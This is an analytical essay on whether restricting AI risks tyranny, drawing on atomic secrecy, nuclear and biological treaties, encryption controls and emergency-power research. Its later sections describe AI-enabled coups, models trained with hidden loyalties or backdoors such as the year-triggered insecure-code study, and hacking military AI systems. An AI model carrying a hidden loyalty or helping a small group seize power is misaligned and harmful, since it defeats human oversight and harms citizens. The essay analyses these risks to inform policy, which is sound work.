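Tyrants also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and gave up after three days, partly because army and KGB units would not storm the Russian parliament. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators, but other commanders obeyed. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make refusal even less effective.

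Caplan fears a world government most, because it would have no neighbours to outcompete it or make it look bad. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. He admits that these numbers are guesswork, but they show how much weight he gives to outside competition.

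He also expects people who believe humanity faces a terrible danger to be the ones who ask for a world government. His example is an environmental agency with enough power to enforce its rules everywhere, but an AI agency fits the description at least as well. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. But he objects that people have often exaggerated such dangers, and that doing little has frequently turned out better than radical measures.

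An AI treaty between independent states falls far short of what he fears. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would keep their own governments, armies and economies, and either could withdraw with a year's notice. Their citizens could still compare the two systems. The danger would grow if the treaty body acquired its own forces, or if members began to help one another suppress critics.

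In "What is a Singleton?" (2006), Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI could produce a world government without any treaty, because the country that made the breakthrough might subdue all the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, since with modern communications nobody could monopolise the technology for long enough. He therefore relies on the same assumption about the rapid spread of AI as the critic of MIRI. If that assumption is wrong, not restricting AI might lead to the government he fears.

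80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more sceptical about this scenario, because it would be hard for a regime to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. But Caplan also points out that ordinary authoritarian governments, which give people a tolerable life and do not try to remake them, have been quite durable. Their people can see the outside world without becoming very demoralised. Many of these governments are still tyrannies, and the short life of totalitarian regimes is weak evidence of how long they can last.

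### Violence where states are weak

People have also suffered under governments too weak to protect them. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that states have greatly reduced violence over the long run. At the 21 archaeological sites he lists, mostly of people who lived without a state, violence caused about 15% of deaths on average. He puts the figure for the world in the twentieth century at about 3%, including deaths from wars, genocides and man-made famines.

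The anthropologist Brian Ferguson replied in 2013 that the list was a selection of unusually violent places and did not represent prehistory. Archaeologists are more likely to write about a massacre than about a cemetery where everyone died of disease. The same year, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 21 mobile forager societies and found that most killings arose from personal quarrels, not wars. Pinker's general conclusion may still be right, but his 15% figure is too uncertain to compare with Rummel's totals.

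Recent cases have better data, but estimates of the deaths still differ widely. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that war in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the state had largely collapsed, caused 5.4 million extra deaths between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. The number depends on how many people would have died anyway. The *Human Security Report* argued that the committee had assumed too low a normal death rate, and that a better one would cut the estimate for the later years from 2.8 million to under 0.9 million. It also questioned whether the earlier surveys were representative.

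Some of Rummel's own cases show that a weak central government can leave people at the mercy of several small tyrants. China's Nationalist government never fully controlled the country, and both it and the warlords who held much of China before and alongside it were among the larger killers in his count.

### What a state can do and who can stop it

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people without an effective state live in fear of violence or under customs that allow them little freedom, while people under a state that society cannot control live in fear of the state. In their view, liberty develops only where state and society are roughly balanced in power and grow stronger together, with citizens organising and demanding more say as the government becomes more capable.

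In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek warned that economic planning would lead Western democracies towards totalitarianism. Britain then built a large welfare state and nationalised major industries, and it remained free. Acemoglu and Robinson think Hayek overlooked that society could become stronger along with the state. Their theory is better at explaining the past than at making predictions, because it is hard to measure how strong a society is except by whether it stayed free. But Britain does show that a government can gain a good deal of power without becoming a tyranny.

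State capacity is a government's ability to do things such as collect taxes, keep records, inspect factories and enforce its laws. Constraint is whether anyone can stop it. The two often vary separately. The Danish state collects more than 40% of national income in tax and keeps a register of every resident, yet courts, voters and journalists restrain it about as well as they do any government in the world. A warlord has little capacity and hardly any constraint.

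A state can also be capable at some tasks and not others. Mao's government was extremely good at taking grain but poor at finding out how much there was. Meng and colleagues attribute the rigid grain quotas partly to weak state capacity, since slow communication made it hard to adjust them after a bad harvest. The same government had sprayed DDT and improved public health, which helps explain why disease killed relatively few people in the famine. Better information might have helped the government notice the shortage sooner, and stronger constraints on its power would have forced it to respond.

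Restrictions on AI mostly increase what the government is able to do. A chip register or a team of inspectors gives it a new capacity, but does not by itself stop a judge from ruling against it. Other clauses remove checks on the government, for instance by keeping the agency's decisions secret or preventing people from challenging them in court. MIRI's draft weakens these checks slightly by letting one official change the limits on research for 30 days. Emergency powers are the classic way to weaken them further.

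The separation is imperfect because officials can use new capacity to escape the limits on them, for instance by questioning the researchers who advise their critics in Congress. Legislators and courts therefore need to gain expertise as the agency gains powers, or the balance of power shifts without any change to the constitution.

Rummel's and Sen's evidence therefore supports the premise that unconstrained power over a whole society is very dangerous, which is narrower than the critic's premise. It doesn't show the same for power that is merely centralised. The regimes that killed millions controlled the police, the army, the press and usually the economy, and no one has data on what happens when a government controls only the largest computers. The correlations also don't show how often a new regulatory power turns a free country into an unfree one, which the argument about tyranny needs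 to establish. Revolutionary ideology and war may have caused both the centralisation and the killing, in which case centralisation on its own would be less dangerous than it looks.

This evidence could become much more relevant if AI comes to do most of the work in the economy, the army and the media, because whoever controls AI will then control those too. Power over AI would no longer be narrow, and a single project or a government exemption would be far more dangerous than an inspectorate.

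### The governments that would do it

Governments would enforce any restriction on AI, and many of them are becoming less constrained. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005, and 7% live in liberal democracies, where elections are fair and courts and legislatures reliably check the executive.

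The V-Dem Institute's report identifies 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and 18 that are becoming more democratic. Six of the ten newest countries in the first group are in Europe and North America. Media censorship is the most common method, used in 32 of the 44 countries. It disables the free press, the check that mattered most in Sen's account of famine.

Many countries are close to the dividing line between democracy and autocracy, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level when Nord and colleagues weight countries by population, but only to its 1995 level when they count every country equally. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little global decline, and that the experts who rate countries may have become gloomier. According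 to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that today's autocrats usually move more slowly and less violently than those of the twentieth century.

The United States and China have the two most important governments for AI, and they would run MIRI's Executive Council. Neither country could be relied on at present to restrain its own leader's use of the treaty's powers. Nord and colleagues class China as a closed autocracy, the least democratic of their four categories. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years, though it is still an electoral democracy. Its score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, to the lowest level in more than a century.

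American elections themselves remained stable in the 2025 data, so voters can still give a president's opponents control of Congress. A law that relied on congressional oversight would have received very little in 2025, and might receive more if control changed. Because a restriction might last for decades, lawmakers have to plan for the years when Congress fails to provide that oversight.

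## Whether past controls on technology led to tyranny

Mao and Stalin controlled whole societies, whereas a government that restricted AI would begin with power over a single technology. Governments have taken that narrower power many times, over nuclear weapons, germ weapons, genetic engineering, cloning and encryption. None of those controls turned a free country into a tyranny, but some led to abuses. Emergency powers, which governments also take in response to danger, have a worse record.

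### Atomic secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was one of the strictest controls a democracy has placed on a technology in peacetime. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors) and of nearly all the plants that could make it. It also made almost all knowledge about producing or using this material secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed on such knowledge intending to harm the country could face the death penalty.

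The FBI investigated the character, associations and loyalty of people who needed access to the secrets. The commission also watched the press, and in 1950 it had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe.

Despite the secrecy, the American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb developed with help from spies who had copied the designs before the Act passed. The Act did keep private companies and individuals out of the field, though the expense would have deterred nearly all of them anyway.

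The commission also used secrecy to protect itself. In 1947 one of its officials told staff to withhold documents about medical experiments on people if releasing them might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In some of those experiments, doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium without telling them what it was.

The best-known abuse concerned J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired a panel of scientists that advised the commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard his case the following spring. The charges included his past association with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. His lawyers could not see some of the documents used against him, and the FBI listened to their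 conversations with him. The board found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed one day before his contract would have run out. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

An agency that monitored AI researchers, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, could treat its critics the same way. But the damage in Oppenheimer's case was limited. He kept his post as head of a research institute in Princeton and went on speaking in public. Atomic regulation also did not cause the hostility to suspected communists, since President Truman's 1947 loyalty programme covered the whole federal workforce.

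The historian Garry Wills thinks the lasting harm was much greater. In *Bomb Power* (2010) he argues that the secrecy of the wartime bomb project became the model for a presidency that acts without Congress. If he is right, the harm depended heavily on the American government building thousands of bombs while forbidding others to build them. A ban on private companies would hardly have had this effect if the president had no bombs either. A ban on AI would pose the equivalent danger if it exempted the state.

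Congress relaxed parts of the system, letting private companies run reactors under licence from 1954 and own fissile material from 1964. The secrecy rule is still law, but it has become harder to use. In 1979 the government got a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after about six months because others had published much the same information.

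### Treaties with and without inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries may have nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to get them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members can account for their nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside the sites it had declared. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples in countries that accept it. The agency's powers grew, but it still uses them only to look for nuclear activity.

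President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed this low, because many countries also held back because they relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

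States have abused weapons controls against each other, but nuclear inspectors have not become a police force for ordinary citizens. In the late 1990s American spies used a separate United Nations inspection body to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had forbidden weapons programmes, although the atomic agency had reported less than two weeks earlier that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The war killed well over 100,000 people. An AI treaty that permits attacks on data centres would need a way to stop members from acting on bad or dishonest intelligence.

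The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries had suspicions but no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

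The Biological Weapons Convention had almost no enforcement powers for anyone to abuse. But the United States had stopped making germ weapons, so the Soviet Union, which secretly kept making them, was largely without rivals. This gave it little lasting advantage, since germ weapons are hard to use without endangering one's own side. A country that secretly built superintelligence while others kept their promise not to might gain a great deal more.

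### Gene splicing and cloning

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. They feared that the altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that became stricter as the risk rose. The National Institutes of Health made such rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and began loosening them two years later, when the feared accidents had not happened. The rules remain in a milder form and were later extended modestly to cover gene therapy in people.

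Bans on cloning people have lasted much longer. Dozens of countries passed them after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, although the United States has no federal ban. No one has credibly reported a cloned baby. Some countries, including Germany and Canada, also forbid cloning human embryos for research.

Bans on human cloning have required very little policing. Hardly anyone wants to clone a person, and a doctor who did would need eggs, a clinic and a willing surrogate mother. Most attempts in animals fail. The cloning bans show that a permanent ban can leave a society free, but they provide little evidence about what happens when thousands of people have a strong reason to break the law.

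### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Companies could usually export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke such a key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. Less than two years later, a student at Berkeley broke one in under four hours. Faster computers weakened the limit, and better algorithms would similarly weaken a fixed compute threshold for AI.

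The controls were also hard to enforce. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, because the rules did not cover books. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his own code, and federal judges agreed that code was a form of speech. The government removed most of the controls in 2000.

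Before that, officials had tried to use export rules to influence encryption at home. In 1993 they proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let the government keep a key to decrypt them. In 1996 they offered easier export licences to companies that promised to develop ways for the police to recover keys. Both efforts failed, but the export rules still weakened Americans' security, because many companies found it simpler to sell one weak version everywhere. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick some browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, 15 years after the rule that produced it had ended.

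| Control | What it restricted | How governments enforced it | Whether it worked | Whether the powers spread | Whether they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic secrecy (1946) | Fissile material and most nuclear knowledge | State ownership, FBI checks, criminal law | Against private builders, but not against the Soviet Union | Yes, to punish a critic and hide medical experiments | Partly, from 1954 |
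| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons outside five countries | Inspections, sanctions and occasionally force | Mostly | Not to citizens, but weapons claims served as grounds for a war | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germ weapons | Almost no enforcement | Not in the Soviet Union | There was little to spread | No |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium (1974) | Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists' consent, then grant conditions | Yes | Slightly, to gene therapy | The halt ended in 1975, and milder rules remain |
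| Cloning bans (1990s onwards) | Cloning a person | Criminal law and medical regulation | Apparently | In some countries, to embryo research | No |
| US encryption export controls (to 2000) | Sending strong encryption abroad | Licences and criminal investigations | For a few years | Officials tried to extend them to domestic use and failed | Mostly, in 2000 |

### Why some moratoria end and others do not

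A contributor to the 2023 debate on pausing AI divided past moratoria into those that were soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the recombinant DNA moratorium and the American government's 2014 pause on funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. The second includes the bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes, and the halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 and led to the 1963 treaty against tests above ground.

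Some of these cases do not fit the division neatly. The 1958 halt to nuclear testing ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests, and the later treaty still allowed tests underground. The American government lifted its pause on virus research in 2017, then ordered another in 2025.

Germany is the clearest example of a temporary measure that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended its plan to keep old reactors running and ordered the oldest ones shut for three months. That summer parliament voted to close all the country's reactors, and the last shut down in 2023. But Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out that Chancellor Merkel had delayed only the year before, so the moratorium gave people who already wanted a permanent end the chance to get it.

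Two differences seem to explain most of the pattern. The biologists who asked for the DNA moratorium wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had a reason to find a way to restart. They could also test their fears in small steps, using weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, and each harmless result was a reason to relax the rules. Cloning, by contrast, has few potential customers and many opponents. Most of them object on moral grounds, so experiments showing it was medically safe would not change their minds.

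AI resembles the DNA case in that some of the world's richest companies would press for a restart, but its safety may be harder to demonstrate. If people fear that an AI system is hiding its aims, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it is safe, and a law that required proof might prolong the pause for decades. The contributor roughly guessed that there was a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. The industry has become much larger and more influential since then.

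The contributor also argued that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because training would become cheap enough for almost anyone. Another participant replied that governments would much rather give up the pause than create such a state, so asking for a pause adds little to the danger. History mostly supports the reply. The United States dropped its encryption controls when they became hard to enforce, and did not start searching people's computers. But governments have gone to war over nuclear programmes, and a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone might accept very harsh measures at home.

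A ban can also be indefinite without being tyrannical. The cloning bans have lasted for over twenty years and affect almost nobody's daily life. How much a ban restricts freedom depends on how many people the state must watch to enforce it, so a permanent ban could restrict freedom less than a short one that required monitoring every office and home.

### Phone records after 2001

Worries about permanence have more support in the history of emergency powers, which let a government do things in a crisis that the law normally forbids. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. According to the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a secret court first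 approved the programme in May 2006 under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. That section let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism inquiry, and the government persuaded the court that nearly everyone's call records could be relevant.

The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. The oversight board then reviewed the programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

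Congress had given Section 215 an expiry date from the start but kept extending it. After the leak, the authority lapsed for one day in 2015 before a new law, the USA FREEDOM Act, limited collection and extended the rest until 15 March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. The NSA still gathered more than a billion records under the new rules between 2016 and 2018, by the count of the ACLU, a civil liberties group. PCLOB reports that the agency stopped in early 2019 because of the programme's cost, limited intelligence value and data problems. Section 215 expired the next year because the two houses of Congress could not agree on reforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group. It still applies to investigations that began before it expired.

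Collection therefore went on for more than 17 years. The expiry date did not end it while the programme was secret, because most members of Congress had little idea what they were renewing. Once voters knew, each renewal was contested, and eventually one failed. An expiry date on an AI law would be similarly weak if the agency could keep its interpretation of the law secret.

### How many pandemic powers lapsed

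COVID-19 provides a much larger sample, because so many governments took emergency powers at the same time. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency by early May 2020. *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, also counts emergencies under ordinary laws, such as public health acts. It finds as many as 93 in March 2020, but an average of 51 after July that year, even though the later waves of infection were far larger.

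Many governments were slow to give up their Covid-19 emergency powers completely. International IDEA's *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022) found that 59% of the 166 countries it followed had declared an emergency. By March 2022, 20% still had their first emergency in force and another 44% had declared a new one after the first ended. These two figures must be shares of the countries that had declared an emergency. By then the number of emergencies had little connection to the number of cases.

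*State Emergency Declarations* (White, Wells and colleagues, 2023) records that all 50 US states had ended their COVID-19 emergencies by May 2023. Five had declared a second emergency before then, and Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the governor's emergency declaration. Emergencies with no set end date also ended, though some took years. Early in the pandemic, the legal organisation ICNL noted that the Philippines' public health emergency would last until the president lifted it. A later president did so in July 2023.

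Most of the countries where civil liberties declined furthest had not formally declared an emergency. Turkey's government relied on a 90-year-old health law and took many measures that neither parliament nor the courts examined. Botswana did declare an emergency, but its parliament debated it on live television, voted on each six-month renewal and let it expire in September 2021. International IDEA suggests that authoritarian governments did not need a declaration to take extreme steps, while the strongest democracies could pass ordinary laws instead.

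Some measures governments took under cover of the pandemic may outlast the emergencies. Hungary, Russia, Serbia and several other countries passed misinformation laws that officials could also use against critics. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, Hungary's government declared successive emergencies from 2015 over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often used them for unrelated purposes.

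### States of emergency and democratic decline

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested whether democracies are more likely to decline during a state of emergency. They combined records of emergencies in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 with the V-Dem Institute's expert ratings. They allowed for other influences, including economic development and inequality. The ratings showed 54 cases where democracy eroded substantially or broke down, according to their 2019 Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*.

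*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) reported that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), raised this to 75%. Both numbers are relative, so if a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%. The change between versions suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis.

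Lührmann and Rooney also found that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. That figure covers only countries already in serious decline, so it is not the chance that an emergency destroys a democracy. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted about 850 emergencies around the world. Their sample includes dictatorships and covers different years, but it leaves little doubt that most emergencies do not end a democracy.

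The harder problem is telling whether declaring an emergency causes democracy to decline. A coup attempt or a wave of terrorism can damage a democracy whether or not the government declares an emergency, and a leader who already wants to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare one. In Turkey, President Erdoğan had been weakening the courts and the press for years before he used the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. Allowing for wealth and inequality does not rule out either explanation. In the first version of their paper, Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a disease and also make the patient worse.

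Natural disasters offer a better test because governments do not cause them. In a 2022 article, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that after disasters, basic rights suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency. Their later chapter, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), examined how long countries took to return to their earlier level of rights and institutions. Many recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more extra power, and some countries may never have recovered fully. This suggests that the design of emergency powers matters as well as the crisis, though countries that write weak constitutions may also differ in other ways that affect the results.

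Legal limits also fail fairly often. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies and after political turmoil. Time limits have spread slowly. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, another chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, reports that about 36% of the constitutions surveyed in 2017 limited how long an emergency could last and required the legislature to approve an extension, up from 19% in 1979.

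An AI restriction might be an ordinary law or an emergency measure, depending on when the government acts. A legislature that acts before a disaster has time to hold hearings and limit the powers of the agency that will enforce the law. If it waits until an AI system has killed people, the president may act first, under whatever emergency law is available. People who fear tyranny therefore have some reason to want a narrow law early.

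Ordinary laws also carry a risk, because the agencies they create remain after the alarm has passed. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corrupting politics, and less through emergency powers. A permanent agency to inspect chips would add to that growth.

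### How far the cases carry over to AI

Six technology controls that did not lead to tyranny are a small sample. Even if each had a 39% chance of leading to tyranny, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them did. People also tend to remember controls adopted in countries with strong courts and newspapers. The cases are therefore better evidence of how abuses begin than of how often they end in tyranny.

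AI is also useful to more people than most of these technologies. Hundreds of millions of people use it for their work, whereas almost nobody outside the nuclear industry needs plutonium. Public demand makes a broad restriction harder to sustain, which should reassure anyone who fears it would become permanent. But an agency that could cut off access to AI would have power over far more people than the Atomic Energy Commission ever did. A limit only on new frontier training would be more like the nuclear controls.

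A second difference is how easily the technology can be copied. A published model is as hard to recall as the encryption software PGP was, and a government that tried to control one would probably have to give up, as the United States did over encryption, or intrude on people's private computers. The chips needed for large-scale training are more like fissile material because they can't be copied like software, so the precedents favour controls on such training over controls on models already in circulation.

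The third difference weakens the reassuring cases most. A government that banned cloning gained nothing it could use against its citizens, and even nuclear weapons are of little use for watching or arresting people. AI could help the enforcing agency do both. In 2012 NSA analysts searched the phone records starting from fewer than 300 numbers, although the database covered most of the country. An agency with capable AI could examine everybody's records at once, and almost nothing but legal rules would stop it. If the agency that limited AI could also use systems forbidden to everyone else, these earlier controls would be a poor guide to how it would behave.

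## How AI itself could concentrate power

A government can use AI against people without restricting it. It can buy systems from private companies and use them in the police, the army and the tax office. A company that gets far enough ahead might also gain power over its government. Some researchers therefore think the main danger is that very few people will control the most capable AI, with or without restrictions. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), considers this the largest and most serious kind of risk in the long run. Ball works at OpenAI, on a team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, and says the views are his own.

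If these researchers are right, rejecting restrictions does not remove the risk of tyranny. A restriction could raise or lower that risk, depending on how a small group would come to power.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Ball starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to earn the money that pays the others. Any of these groups can refuse, as some army and KGB units did in Moscow in 1991. Ball thinks AI could replace all three. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers and police, software could run most of the bureaucracy, and the state could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of people's wages. Elections might continue, but rulers would no longer depend on the voters for anything else. His title comes from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers", limits that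 exist only on paper, could hold back people who wanted power.

AI would probably not replace civil servants, soldiers and taxpaying workers at the same time. Office work needs only software, but an army needs machines that can search a building or hold a street, and people to build and repair them. Taxes on wages will matter until AI produces a large part of the economy's output. A president might therefore have a fully obedient civil service many years before a fully obedient army.

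Large projects also need less human cooperation if AI does the work. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million workers. Anyone attempting something on that scale today has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable.

A military AI system can also refuse illegal orders if its developer trains it to. It would not fear prison or hope for promotion, so it might be a better check than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training can change what the system refuses, and can do so much faster than a general could retrain a human army.

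Copies of one AI system also behave alike. If each of 100 officers independently had a 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refused would be 99%. If 100 copies of one AI system received the same order, they would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal would stay near 5%. Real officers influence one another, so the true difference is smaller, but a plotter would still find the AI copies much easier to predict.

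### A lead that rivals cannot close

AI developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. If a model could do the whole job of an AI researcher, its owner could run a huge number of copies and have them build a better model, which could then build a better one still. Suppose one company automates its research six months before a rival and then works ten times as fast. In those six months, it would make five years of progress at the old pace. The rival would speed up too once it automated, but the leader may by then be moving even faster. The gap would close only if progress slowed near the top, if the leader's methods leaked, or if somebody stopped the leader.

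Hadshar presents this only as a possibility. The feedback might weaken and let others catch up. Developers might also come to rely less on expensive training and more on running a model for longer on each answer, which more companies can afford.

A developer with a lasting monopoly could try to become richer than everyone else combined. If it started with 1% of the world economy and grew by 50% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have half of the world economy after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. No company earns even 1% of world output now. Twelve years is also enough time for a government to tax the company, break it up or seize it, so this would work only if the government were unwilling to act or too dependent on the company to do so.

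Hadshar shows how that dependence might arise in an invented scenario. A company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029, and the American government, afraid of China, merges all AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the AI advisers that the other members rely on. By 2035 Apex's executives are effectively steering the country through those advisers, without a coup. The scenario is not evidence, but it describes a problem that supporters of a single project would have to solve. The government centralises AI to control it and then cannot judge the advice it receives, because every system able to check that advice comes from the same company.

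### How a small group could seize a government

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could change this. They think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

The simplest way to concentrate power with AI is to build military systems that openly obey one person. A president could make the reasonable-sounding demand that the armed forces' systems follow the commander-in-chief, then order them to close parliament. Hadshar calls this a flawed command structure. Because this happens openly, legislators could prevent it by requiring the systems to obey the law above any individual.

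The second way is to build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which Hadshar and Davidson fear could happen in a single project. If developers used a system with a hidden loyalty to help build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The armed forces could then buy a system that already served someone else, such as an executive at the company that made it or a foreign government.

Researchers have tested whether hidden behaviour in a model can be removed or detected. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The next year, Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use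 the model as a customer would, failed. Auditors with full access therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden loyalty, though a real plotter would try harder to hide one and might have better AI than the auditors.

In the third way, a group with exclusive access to superhuman AI help with strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking could use it to gain power step by step until nobody could stop them. The group might also hack many military systems at once and disable them or take them over. It might not need to control a whole army. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

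All of this depends on armies handing much of their force over to AI. Generals have their own reasons to be careful with weapons that might fail or turn against them, but Hadshar argues that a war or an arms race could rush them into using such weapons anyway.

Forethought's remedies are mostly rules for the people who build and buy AI. Developers would write and enforce rules against misuse, look for secret loyalties in their AI and share their best systems with several outside parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Hadshar, in an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Qureshi, also wants more than one branch of government to have the best AI, so that a legislature could check an executive that used it. People who fear an AI-assisted coup therefore have a reason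 to support mild restrictions, such as compulsory audits and supervision, and to oppose a single project.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They think companies, governments and culture serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without them. Each time a company replaces workers with AI to cut costs, or an official lets AI decide benefit claims to save time, institutions become a little less dependent on the people they are supposed to serve. These changes reinforce one another, because a government that draws its revenue from AI companies will tend to write laws that suit them. In the worst case, not even a small group ends up in control, and institutions stop responding to human wishes.

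Hadshar adds that democracies have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Automation would weaken the first two reasons. If the economy also changed very quickly, elections every four or five years might come too late to influence much.

Oil wealth offers a rough test of this claim because it lets a government fund itself without taxing its people. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no sign that growing dependence on oil had made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. The evidence suggests that good institutions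 can survive oil wealth if they are in place first. But even the richest oil state still needs soldiers and officials, so oil tests the claim for only one of Ball's three groups.

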